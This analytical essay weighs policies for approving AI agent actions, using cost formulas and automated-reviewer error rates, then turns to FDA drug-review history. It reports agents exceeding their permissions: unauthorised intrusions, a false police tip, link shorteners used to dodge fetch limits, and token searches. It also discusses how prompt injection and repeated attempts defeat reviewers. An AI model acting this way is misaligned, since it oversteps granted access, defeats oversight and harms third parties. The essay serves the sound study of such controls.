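H = (1 − p)(1 − a)B/(pm)

For the automated reviewer, this threshold is 999 × 0.996/0.17, or about 5,850. If a false approval does more harm than that, denying everything is better. If the harm, H, is below (1 − p)aB/(p(1 − m)), or about 4.8, the reviewer isn't worth having, because its false denials do more harm than it prevents.

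| Reviewer | Allow everything if H is below | Deny everything if H is above |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer | 4.8 | 5,850 |
| Person answering prompts | 220 | 1,120 |

Review is the cheapest policy when the harm falls between the two figures in a row. For the automated reviewer, the upper figure is more than a thousand times the lower one, so a very rough estimate of the harm is often good enough to choose a policy. For the person, it is only about five times the lower one.

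Even where the automated reviewer is clearly the best choice, most of its denials would be mistakes. In the example, it denies about four safe requests and 0.83 harmful ones per 1,000, so about five of every six denials are false. The four false denials do 4 units of harm in total, while the correct ones prevent 1,660 units. A user who looks through the blocked actions will mostly find harmless ones and may wrongly conclude that the reviewer is far too strict.

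In this example, a stricter reviewer would even do better. The fast filter in Claude Code's reviewer (8.5% false denials, 6.6% misses) would by itself produce a loss of 217 units, 132 from misses and 85 from false denials, compared with 344 for the filter and the slower check together. At this base rate, the filter alone produces the smaller loss once H passes about 780.

That calculation leaves out how refusals accumulate. If an agent needs 200 harmless actions reviewed, the filter alone would refuse 17 of them on average. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 refusals, so many long sessions would end up with a person reviewing actions, and people are the weaker reviewers. Anthropic's choice of two stages is sensible for ordinary programming, but a company whose agent could affect its payroll or power supply might reasonably choose the stricter setting and accept the interruptions.

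### Can the inputs be trusted?

The 17% rate comes from a small test, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Across that range, the automated reviewer's loss in the example is between 184 and 604 units, still less than the 999 from denying everything. But the break-even value of H falls from about 11,100 at a 9% rate to about 3,300 at 30%. For a capability with H around 5,000, the test is too small to show whether to review or to deny.

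The base rate is harder to estimate, and an error in it matters just as much. The break-even H rises to about 58,600 if one request in 10,000 is harmful instead of one in 1,000, and falls to about 580 if one in 100 is harmful.

The number of denials alone doesn't establish the base rate of harmful requests. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's automated reviewer denied seven of 720 requests. If all seven denials were correct, and the reviewer caught 90.3% of harmful requests as it did in tests, roughly one request in 93 was harmful. But there may have been no harmful requests if all seven denials were mistakes.

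The base rate also depends heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests where it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. When it widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds, it found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, a rate of one in 120 million. These rates are per transcript, not per request, and cover only severe incidents that Anthropic detected, but a single base rate for all of Claude's work would still be far too low for hacking tests and far too high for most other work.

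Attackers can also change the base rate. Once people learn that a company's agent can send files to outsiders, some will try prompt injection. If that raises p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, using the automated reviewer in the example leads to losses of about 3,400 units per 1,000 requests, compared with 990 for denying everything. A capability that is safe to allow with review while few people use it can therefore become unsafe once it is popular enough to attract attacks.

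Attackers can also raise the miss rate by looking for requests that the reviewer tends to approve. Trębacz and colleagues found such requests when they attacked their own system. After Anthropic strengthened its reviewer against Apollo Research's attacks, the reviewer caught about half of the held-back attacks it had previously missed, but it began to miss about 2% of those it had previously caught. Attackers may also be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of approval, which was the miss rate across Apollo's attacks, 20 attempts would give a 77% chance of at least one success.

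### Errors that come together

The formula multiplies an average miss rate by an average harm, which works when the mistakes are independent and their damage adds up. But many copies of one agent, checked by copies of one reviewer, may not make independent mistakes.

Suppose a company has three copies of its customer database, and three agents each ask to delete one. If the reviewer's 17% miss rate applies independently to each request, it has a 0.17³ chance of approving all three, or about 1 in 200. If it gives all three the same verdict because they are worded the same way, the chance is 17%, or about 1 in 6. The average number of deleted copies is the same in both cases, but the company is about 35 times as likely to lose its data permanently in the second.

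Some evidence suggests that the errors cluster. Most of the automated reviewer's misses came from wrongly concluding that the user had agreed. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no version that gained more than it lost. The four unauthorised intrusions also share a cause. All happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

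A second reviewer helps less than its error rate suggests if it tends to miss the same things as the first. Two independent reviewers that each miss 17% would together miss about 3% (0.17 × 0.17). Two copies of one model with the same instructions might still miss nearly 17%. A company that wants a real second check should use a different kind of check, such as a fixed rule that blocks all backup deletions.

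### Harm without a known limit

An average estimated from past incidents can also be far too low when a few false approvals do most of the damage. If 999 false approvals in 1,000 do 100 units of harm each and the other one does 10 million, the true average is about 10,100. But a company that has recorded 200 false approvals has an 82% chance of having seen only the small kind, so it would probably estimate H at 100.

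If H is 100, using the automated reviewer leads to a loss of about 21 units per 1,000 requests, and denying everything looks far too cautious at 999. If H is set to its true average, the loss with the reviewer rises to about 1,720, well above the loss from denying everything. The company's records are accurate, but they cover too short a period to include the event that matters most. Studies of drug approvals have the same problem when they cover only years without a case like Vioxx.

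The worst case in this example has a limit, but for some capabilities, such as helping to design a pathogen, nobody knows the limit. The estimate of average harm then depends almost entirely on a guess about the worst cases, and two sensible people's guesses can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### What a denied request can't teach

A refused request leaves no evidence of whether the refusal was right, so a gatekeeper that denies every request learns nothing new. Its estimate of p stays where it was when the denial began, no matter how much the agent improves.

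A limited trial can supply the missing evidence. The gatekeeper allows some requests under conditions where a mistake can't do much damage, then checks every outcome. If n requests go through without any harm, the base rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. (If the true rate were exactly 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no harm.)

In the worked example, allowing everything has a lower expected loss than denying everything only if p is below 1 in 2,001. Showing that would take about 6,000 harmless requests in a row. Moving from denial to automated review takes less evidence. Review has the lower expected loss whenever p is below about 1 in 342, which about 1,030 harmless requests in a row would show. An agent that acts every ten seconds could make that many requests in three hours, though checking the outcomes properly would take much longer.

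The requests in a trial have to resemble those the agent will make later. A test with friendly users can't show what p will be once attackers arrive, and even thousands of harmless requests provide little evidence of how bad a rare disaster would be. Trials are therefore much better for estimating p than H, and gatekeepers need other ways to limit H.

### Ways to limit the harm

If someone can undo an action, the harm from a false approval depends on how likely the repair is to work and what it costs. Write r for the chance that the repair works and R for its cost. The average harm is then

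rR + (1 − r)H

With H = 2,000, a repair that takes 5 units and works 99% of the time reduces the average harm to about 25 units. Allowing everything then loses 25 units per 1,000 requests, automated review loses about 8, and denying everything still loses 999. Review's advantage over allowing everything disappears if each check takes more than 0.017 units, or about ten seconds at ten minutes per unit.

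Repair only works if somebody notices the damage in time, and some damage can't be repaired at all. A user can restore an overwritten file, but can't take back a customer list after a stranger has read it.

Isolation limits the damage a mistake can do. An agent confined to a copy of a database can damage only the copy. By default, the Codex sandbox restricts the agent's file changes to one folder and blocks network access. But isolation can fail, as it did in the hacking tests that Claude was told were offline, so someone should test the boundary by trying to cross it. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the boundary, where their reviewer doesn't check its actions.

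Fast detection also limits harm. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI now has monitoring tools meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in half an hour. A pause at that point may come soon enough to stop a slow search for passwords, but not a single command that deletes everything.

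### Defaults for five capabilities

A gatekeeper choosing defaults needs a way to compare harms. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, where a 0 could be overwriting a scratch file in the user's own workspace, a 7 deleting rows from a live database, and a 10 leaking a company's entire source code. The grades rank harms well enough for a first sorting, but they can't be used directly in the formula because a 10 may be thousands of times worse than a 7.

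| Capability | Harm from a false approval | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|
| Reading project files | Small, unless the agent can also send out what it reads | Allow, except for passwords and keys |
| Editing files under version control | Small, since the user can restore the old version | Allow without review |
| Sending data outside | Often permanent | Deny, except to approved destinations |
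| Spending money | At most the spending limit | Allow up to a low total, review above it |
| Deleting production data | From a few minutes' work to the whole business | Deny, with short exceptions |

Claude Code already treats the first two roughly this way. File reads and searches skip its reviewer because they can't change anything. Edits inside the project skip it because version control keeps every earlier version of a file, so people can inspect and reverse the edits.

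Reading can be harmful, though. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent got a login error and began searching settings files for other access tokens without asking. Such a token may belong to a different task, and Anthropic's rules block the search. A web page from a stranger can also contain a prompt injection, so a gatekeeper should be more careful about what an agent may do after reading one.

Permissions can be much more dangerous together than separately. An agent can leak confidential files only if it can both read them and send information out. A gatekeeper that reviews these two capabilities one at a time may judge each of them safe and miss the danger of the combination.

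When an agent sends data outside, the destination matters more than the command. A `git push` that is routine for the team's private repository can leak code if the repository is public, so Anthropic's reviewer now checks which kind it is. In one internal incident, after an upload to a company drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer blocked the attempt.

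Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Users who still want to send them can run the command themselves or leave auto mode, so a false denial delays them by perhaps a minute, while the harm from a false approval could be permanent. A flat denial is easy to justify when B is that small and H is that large.

Spending is unusual because a gatekeeper can limit H, the loss from an unwanted purchase, by setting a spending limit. If wrongly denying a purchase loses $1 and one purchase in 1,000 is unwanted, denying everything is a mistake unless an unwanted purchase costs more than $999 on average. A $50 limit keeps the loss well below that, so the agent can safely go ahead. The limit has to apply to total spending, because an agent that makes a $50 purchase every ten seconds spends $18,000 in an hour.

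The case for denying by default is strongest for deleting production data. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of chips. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran. But if a reviewer misses even a few percent of such commands, few companies would want to rely on it. A narrow exception like the one for the payroll database in the earlier example is safer, provided someone has tested the backup and the agent can't delete it.

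These defaults should change as evidence comes in. An agent that has handled thousands of small payments correctly might get a higher limit, and one that has started reading email from the public might lose its permission to send files.

### The October 2026 suspension of internet access

Anthropic applied a flat denial to its own models in October 2026. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which test what its models can and will do.

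Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

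According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked in a test on 18 July to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later.

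Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Persistence helps limit the harm from false denials, but it also makes correct denials less effective, because the agent's workaround may be just as harmful as the original action. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same tendency in Codex. OpenAI trained it to finish tasks, and it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. They stop Codex automatically after repeated denials.

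Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the intrusions it reported in the summer. Suspending all live access looks excessive given the harm observed so far, but luck was part of the reason the harm was so limited. Detectives who believed a false tip could have pursued an innocent person, and a command run on a stranger's server can do more damage than the model predicts or its testers expect.

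The suspension may also have set researchers back fairly little, since they can run many tests on saved copies of websites. If the copies preserve 90% of a test's value, each false denial loses 0.1 units instead of 1, and the break-even H in the worked example falls from 5,850 to 585, which makes denial easier to justify. A spending limit has the opposite effect, making approval easier to justify.

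Some tests have to run on live websites. A saved copy can't show how Claude reacts when a site changes its layout or requires a payment, and the behaviour that prompted the suspension appeared on live sites. If the suspension lasts too long, Anthropic will know less about how its models act on the real web, where its customers use them, which would reduce safety somewhat.

A less drastic rule would let Claude read live pages but not submit forms. That would have stopped the false tip, but it might not have stopped the other incidents, because some badly built websites perform an action when a visitor opens a link, and Claude's use of link shorteners shows that it can bypass a simple filter.

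According to the headline of Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the suspension will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Taken literally, that standard would keep access off permanently, since no number of successful trials can prove that the next one will succeed. A usable standard would set an acceptable rate of unwanted actions and specify the evidence needed to show that the actual rate is below that limit.

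Anthropic already has part of that evidence. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent tests and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox to reach something it shouldn't, though models had used several configuration errors.

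Most of this evidence concerns escapes, but the police tip was not an escape, because the test itself sent Claude to the live page where it misused a form. Before restoring access, Anthropic would need to measure how often its monitors catch that kind of mistake. It could test the monitors on the known incidents and many altered versions of them, and count false alarms during ordinary browsing sessions.

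Access could then return in stages, starting with read-only access to websites whose owners have agreed to take part. If 3,000 varied sessions passed without an unwanted action, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. Next, the agent could submit forms on test sites where a false report does no harm. Someone would have to read the logs promptly, because a trial gives false reassurance if a mistake goes unnoticed for 81 days.

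### Do catastrophic harms need a different rule?

Under the cost formula, enough gains elsewhere can make up for any loss. That is reasonable for a deleted file and perhaps for a bankrupt company, but much less so for a pandemic or the permanent loss of human control over AI, because nobody would be able to collect the later gains or learn from the mistake.

Small risks per action also add up quickly. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes about 3.15 million actions a year. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 96%. A reviewer that stopped 83% of these disasters would only lower that chance to about 41%. A tester who watches an agent for a week can't tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, so nobody knows the per-action risk that the formula requires.

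These are good reasons for a precautionary rule, under which the gatekeeper denies a capability that might cause an irreversible catastrophe until someone shows that it is acceptably safe, without weighing its everyday benefits. Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when it launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, before establishing that the model needed them. The blogger thezvi defended this reasoning in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that a company that might need such protection soon needs it now.

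That precaution imposed a fairly small burden because Anthropic still released the model. The company made the model's parameters harder to steal and took measures against its misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it expected Claude to refuse only a very narrow set of topics. A precautionary rule is much easier to defend when it covers a few dangerous uses rather than everything a model can do.

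The main difficulty is that denial can cause catastrophes too. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes flaws that an unreleased research model found in some of the world's most widely used software. The model's attacks include one that runs an attacker's code in Chrome after a single click, and one that does so on Linux without any click. A rule against letting models look for such flaws would have left them in place for a criminal or a hostile government to find. Slow approval of medicines causes the same kind of harm.

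A rule that only forbids options that might end in catastrophe doesn't help when both allowing and denying a capability might. The gatekeeper then has to compare the two risks, including how likely attackers are to get the same capability elsewhere. If attackers will have it in six months, a year-long ban on defensive use leaves defenders worse off for the second half of the year.

Precaution works best when the worst result of denial is limited and the gatekeeper can reverse it later. Anthropic's suspension of web access meets these conditions fairly well, since a few months of poorer tests is a tolerable loss if the company is willing to restore access. Denying vulnerability research meets them badly, because anyone else can still exploit a flaw that defenders haven't found.

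The gatekeeper can often avoid choosing between the two catastrophes by limiting who gets the capability. Anthropic used its research model to find flaws without releasing it, which kept the model from attackers while the defensive work went ahead. This still leaves out defenders without access and depends on the company keeping the model secure. But unlike a flat denial or a general release, a limited release reduces H while keeping the most valuable part of B.

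## Who ends up bearing the costs?

The cost formula adds everyone's losses together, so a dollar lost by a developer counts the same as a dollar lost by a stranger. But whoever decides on a request bears only some of those losses, which can distort the decision.

A refusal or delay usually costs the applicant money first, though the applicant may then pass the cost on. Suppose three companies sell similar coding agents, and a new review requirement adds $3 million to the cost of each launch. All three have to recover the money, so prices probably rise and customers pay much of it. If the reviewer delays only one of the three, that company can't charge more than its rivals, so its owners bear the loss. The rivals also gain some of its customers. A fourth company that expected a $2 million profit without the requirement never launches, and the people who would have liked its product go without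 it.

Customers can also end up with a worse product. When Fable 5 came back in July, it blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Replit's iPhone users spent four months with an old version of the app.

Medical devices provide some evidence on prices. The FDA requires the most testing for Class III devices and less for Class II, and it occasionally moves a type of device down a class. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Parker Rogers compared the types that moved with similar types that didn't. After moves from Class III to Class II, which included spinal implants and contact lenses, the number of newcomers to the market rose tenfold. Procedures using the devices became 40% cheaper, judging by claims from one university hospital system. Patients and insurers had apparently been paying for the stricter review, largely because it weakened competition. But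 the FDA presumably chose to move types it understood well, so newer kinds of product might not show the same gains.

The next table shows what each party can lose from each error, and whether anyone is likely to notice.

| Party | Loss from a false denial | Visible? | Loss from a false approval | Visible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Sales, and the work of applying | Yes, to the applicant | Refunds, lawsuits, reputation | Yes |
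| User | A useful product, or a cheaper one | Rarely | Money, data or health | Often, but sometimes years later |
| Reviewer | Usually nothing | Rarely | Blame, perhaps an investigation | Yes |
| Rival firm | Usually nothing, and it may gain sales | Rarely | Sales lost to a bad product, and trust in the whole field | Partly |
| Third party | Protection, such as a security flaw that defenders would have fixed | Almost never | Harm from a product they never chose | Only if someone traces the cause |

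### Why reviewers lean towards refusal

Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, described from experience what the table shows for reviewers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Danger of Too Much Caution* quotes him as saying that the FDA could not find "a single instance where a Congressional committee investigated the failure" to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Henninger's version of the quotation adds that Congress was likely to investigate the individuals involved as well as the agency.

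The 1973 Senate hearings discussed missing drugs, but Senator Nelson used the hearings to challenge Peltzman. Vioxx fits Schmidt's pattern better. *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation* (Carpenter, 2006) describes several high-profile Senate Finance Committee hearings after the drug's withdrawal and a highly critical report from Congress's auditors.

Reviewers can be honoured for a correct refusal. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal in August 1962 for keeping thalidomide off the market. Senator Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked her story to the Washington Post to help pass that year's drug law, according to a former FDA employee's article in Asterisk about Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency. Kelsey deserved the medal, but a reviewer who approved a good drug a year early would probably not receive a similar honour.

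The economist Alex Tabarrok gives the best-known version of this argument in FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015). Newspapers can find and write about the victims when the FDA approves a bad drug, but when it fails to approve a good one, people die too and "the bodies are buried in an invisible graveyard". He adds that false approvals, unlike false denials, tend to get corrected, though with Vioxx that took five years.

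Secrecy helps to hide the deaths that occur when regulators delay or withhold useful drugs. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 867 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, of which 324 still had no approval in September 2000. At the time of the study, the law barred the FDA from acknowledging an application before approving it, so a patient who might have wanted one of those 324 drugs could not have learned from the FDA that it existed.

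The same study calls approval "reputationally irreversible". A quick recall doesn't repair the damage to the agency's reputation, and may worsen it because the agency is admitting a mistake. Waiting another month always gives the agency a little more information, and the harm from the delay falls on other people.

### When patients can name themselves

The people a refusal harms sometimes know they are being harmed, though Tabarrok's argument assumes they don't. On 11 October 1988, a large group of AIDS activists gathered at the FDA's headquarters near Washington, chanting "No more deaths!" They knew their diagnosis and which drugs companies were testing, and many expected to die before the reviews ended.

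Carpenter thinks the FDA protects its reputation with several audiences, and that organised patients became one of them in the 1980s. Being too slow could then damage the agency's reputation as well. Asterisk quotes him as saying that the threat to the FDA's "moral reputation" from AIDS and cancer patients changed its behaviour far more than complaints about the drug lag had. Henninger writes that the press had historically supported the FDA's caution but came to support the patients.

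After the protest, the FDA became more willing to approve drugs for serious diseases on limited evidence, and it introduced accelerated approval in 1992. Grossman argues in *AIDS Activists, FDA Regulation, and the Amendment of America’s Drug Constitution* that the activists permanently changed how the agency interprets and applies its governing statute. The FDA had already approved AZT and relaxed its import policy before the protest in October 1988, so the protest can't explain every change. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* examines how the wider political climate influenced the reforms of that period.

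Pressure from patients can correct a reviewer's caution, but it does so unevenly. In the 2004 study, 289 more Washington Post stories mentioning a disease were associated with a review about nine months shorter. The disease's death rate and the number of people who had it made no measurable difference. These results are tentative because the study lacked data on many diseases. If the pattern is real, patients whose disease gets little coverage wait longest, however ill they are.

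The pressure also fades once one treatment is available. Political demand for AIDS drugs weakened after the FDA approved AZT, and until 1992 the agency took longer to review later drugs, although some were arguably better.

Patient groups have since become more professional, partly with money from drug companies, so a reviewer who listens to them may also be hearing the views of the company seeking approval. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, despite limited evidence that it helped. Critics saw this as a sign that the agency had grown too close to patient advocates.

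### Gatekeepers who gain from approval

Unlike Schmidt's reviewers, who had nothing to gain from a drug's sales, an AI company deciding whether its own model is ready has reason to approve too much. It gains from the release, but if someone uses the model to attack a hospital or bank, the harm may fall on customers who never used the model.

A company can harm outsiders even when it sells nothing. OpenAI decided to run the internal tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face had no say. The European pathology companies that certified their own products also made the decision themselves, though any mistake could harm patients.

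A cautious developer also loses sales to less careful rivals, while most of the benefit of its caution goes to people who will never know about it. An outside reviewer doesn't have that conflict of interest, but does fear being blamed for approving something harmful. A reviewer therefore needs some independence from the applicant's revenue and some reason to care about good products that never reach the public.

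### Why large companies get through faster

Review also burdens some applicants more than others. In the 2004 study, the FDA approved over 40% of applications from the largest drug companies within 15 months, compared with 15% of those from small ones. About one in four drugs from small companies was never approved.

Favouritism is one possible reason, but Carpenter and colleagues found little sign of it. Companies that spent more on lobbying seemed to get faster reviews in some versions of the analysis, but the effect disappeared after accounting for how many drugs each company had submitted before. Foreign companies, which can't contribute directly to American campaigns, waited about two months less than domestic ones. The test is limited because it used lobbying figures from only 1997 and 1998 to represent two decades.

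Experience explained much more of the large companies' advantage, between 30% and 55%. Companies with six more past submissions had reviews about three months shorter. The suggested reason is that reviewers who know a company's methods have less to find out about its next drug.

Another possibility is that experienced companies write better applications. The paper argues that this is unlikely to explain the result, partly because past submissions mattered more for companies formed by mergers. A large, newly merged company already knows the FDA well, but the agency still has a lot to learn about the new company. The paper notes that this evidence isn't definitive.

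A company that gets a faster review because its application is better has earned it, but a company that gets one because it is familiar to reviewers may not have. By the paper's reasoning, familiarity can outweigh a safety record slightly below the industry average. A newcomer with a safer product could then wait longer, even though no reviewer was deliberately favouring anyone.

Safety records after approval could help distinguish between these explanations. If large companies submit better applications, their quickly approved products should cause fewer problems than other companies' products. If reviewers are going easy on them, those products should cause more. A gatekeeper could also hide the applicant's name from reviewers for some requests, which would be easier with a small app than with a 100,000-page drug application.

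Even impartial review can hurt small companies badly. A $2 million application costs a company with $200 million in sales 1% of its revenue, but a company with $5 million in sales 40%. Using British productivity as a comparison, Thomas (1990) found in *Regulation and Firm Size* that FDA regulation had devastated research productivity at smaller American drug companies. The largest companies suffered only moderate declines and apparently gained overall, because weaker competition increased their sales. Rogers found that when the FDA relaxed its rules for devices, innovation increased most among small and inexperienced firms.

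Large AI developers have a similar head start in the government's review of frontier models. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that the White House showed its framework to selected companies in August and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published.

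This doesn't show that the reviews themselves favour large developers. Officials had a practical reason to brief the companies most likely to have a covered model, and the framework exempts open-weight models for now. But if the government ends that exemption, open-source developers will have to catch up with companies that have known the rules for months.

Drug regulation suggests that regulators can help newcomers by explaining what they expect. In 1982 the young biotech company Genentech didn't ask the FDA whether it would accept the measure of success in one of its trials, and was surprised by the rejection. According to Asterisk, the FDA now routinely meets companies to explain its expectations and publishes detailed guidance. A newcomer can learn from that guidance some of what an established company learned from its many past applications.

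### The agent's user as reviewer

A programmer who answers an agent's permission prompts is applicant, user and reviewer at once. They lose their own time immediately if they block a safe action, but if they reflexively approve a dangerous one, they may hurt someone who never agreed to the risk, such as a customer whose records the agent leaks.

In the last section's example, a false denial loses 1 unit of value and a false approval causes 2,000 units of harm. If everyone's losses count and no better reviewer is available, it is right to refuse any action with more than a 1 in 2,001 chance of being harmful. But suppose that only 5% of the harm, or 100 units, falls on the programmer. A programmer who counts only their own losses will refuse only when the chance exceeds 1 in 101. At the example's base rate of 1 harmful action in 1,000, that programmer would allow everything, although denying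 everything would be better for people as a whole.

Even without approval fatigue, a selfish user who read every prompt and judged the odds perfectly would approve too much. Clearer prompts can help people who want to protect others but don't understand the command, though they do less for someone whose manager wants the work finished quickly.

The user also tends to get the blame whether the agent is too cautious or not cautious enough. If the agent waits too long, the user's work is late. If it deletes a database, the log records that the user clicked "yes", but is less likely to record that the prompt was the fiftieth that day or that it didn't explain what the command would do. Blaming users does little good when they had no realistic chance of making a better decision.

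An automated reviewer takes over most of the labour, but Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their reviewers offer no guarantee, so the user or a third party may still bear the losses when one misses something. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for permissions they deliberately widened, vendors for misses in categories they promised to block, and employers for giving people more approval prompts than they had time to read.

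### Fees and deadlines

User fees make applicants pay for faster review. In 2008 they covered about half of the $680 million the FDA spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The FDA's headcount more than doubled between 2008 and 2019. According to an article in Asterisk, the drug lag is gone and the agency has recently been the world's fastest reviewer.

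Extra staff help most when a gatekeeper is almost fully occupied. In the earlier queue, a reviewer who could handle 10 requests an hour and received 9.5 took two hours on average to answer each one. Raising capacity by 10%, to 11 an hour, cuts that time by two-thirds, to 40 minutes. If a fee funds the extra staff, applicants pay it first and probably recover part of it from customers. A flat fee is hardest on small companies, but a gatekeeper can avoid this by scaling the fee to revenue. It should also charge the same for a refusal as for an approval. Even then, outsiders may distrust a reviewer that depends on applicants' money, as many have distrusted the FDA.

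Deadlines cost less than staff, but they may shift the burden from applicants to patients. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) describes a 2008 study by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, which used approval times for all the new molecular entities that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Of the drugs approved shortly before the deadlines that came with user fees, 14% were later withdrawn or had a new "black box" warning of a severe danger added to their labels, compared with 3% of the others.

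The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, said the FDA's own records had also omitted many, and published corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, about 13 (15%) had a serious problem, compared with about 11 (5%) of 226 others. Because these counts are small, reclassifying even a few drugs could change the result noticeably.

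*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with a longer record and showed convincingly that deadlines affect when the FDA decides. Approvals of ordinary drugs bunched around the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months, and around the tenth after Congress shortened it to ten. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new black box warning and seven times the odds of a withdrawal for safety. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that reviewers under pressure have less time to settle warnings and risk-management plans. A poorer decision is harder to notice than a missed deadline because its effects may take years to show.

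In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out factors that could affect both a drug's timing and its safety. When they corrected the data and included some of those factors, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his side had a stake in the answer, as Carpenter's did. The new result also doesn't prove that deadlines are harmless, because serious safety problems are rare and a study could easily miss a real effect. The evidence is strong that deadlines bunch decisions together, but suggestive at best that they made drugs more dangerous.

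Reviewers also seem to hurry without a formal deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals across several major markets came in December, compared with the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these rushes had more reported side effects, although the December drugs didn't appear more complex than the others. Cohen, Gurun and Li roughly estimate that the rushes lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, not counting any lives saved by getting the drugs sooner.

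They also suggest that rushed reviewers approve drugs instead of rejecting them because people judge agencies by the number of approvals, which is visible at once, while side effects emerge slowly. This is the opposite of the bias Schmidt described. Both biases may exist, since reviewers could delay drugs that might cause a scandal and still approve ordinary ones before Christmas.

Cohen and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved during a busy period get another review before the final go-ahead. A simpler version for AI models with a 30-day review would let reviewers extend a few difficult cases if they publish a reason. The rule for an expired deadline also determines who bears the burden of a slow review. If the model is refused by default, applicants and users bear it, and if it is approved by default, third parties bear more of the risk.

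### Reasons, appeals, liability and pay

If a gatekeeper publishes its reasons and error rates, false denials can damage its reputation. An agency that had to report how many of its refusals an audit found to be wrong would have a reason to avoid excessive caution, even without public protest. It should also report false approvals from the same audit, or reviewers could improve their published record just by approving more. Applicants may object because publication tells competitors and investors about their failures, so the agency may have to delay releasing some details.

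An independent appeal moves part of the cost of a mistaken refusal back to the gatekeeper. Independence matters, since Apple hears appeals against its own removals and restored only 1.6% of the apps involved. But if an appeal costs $5,000 and has a 10% chance of success, it is worth making only when approval is worth more than $50,000, so a volunteer with a useful free app will probably give up. It would help if the gatekeeper refunded successful appellants' costs. Appeals usually correct only refusals, because the people a bad approval will hurt don't yet know to object, so a gatekeeper that worries only about appeals will approve too much.

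Liability makes companies pay for the harm their approved products do. Rogers found that reports of harm fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I, which removed the testing requirement and exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits. The improvement was greatest among larger firms. Small firms have less to fear from a large claim because they can escape it by going bankrupt. But some kinds of harm increased after devices moved from Class III to Class II, so lighter review wasn't always safer.

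Lawsuits can also remove good products. Henninger writes that the manufacturer of the Copper-7 contraceptive withdrew it in 1986 after settling 450 cases, although the FDA had ruled it safe. He says the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug used by 33 million women, had never lost a case but withdrew the drug rather than fight about 700 more. Patients lost access to both products, much as they would have after a false denial.

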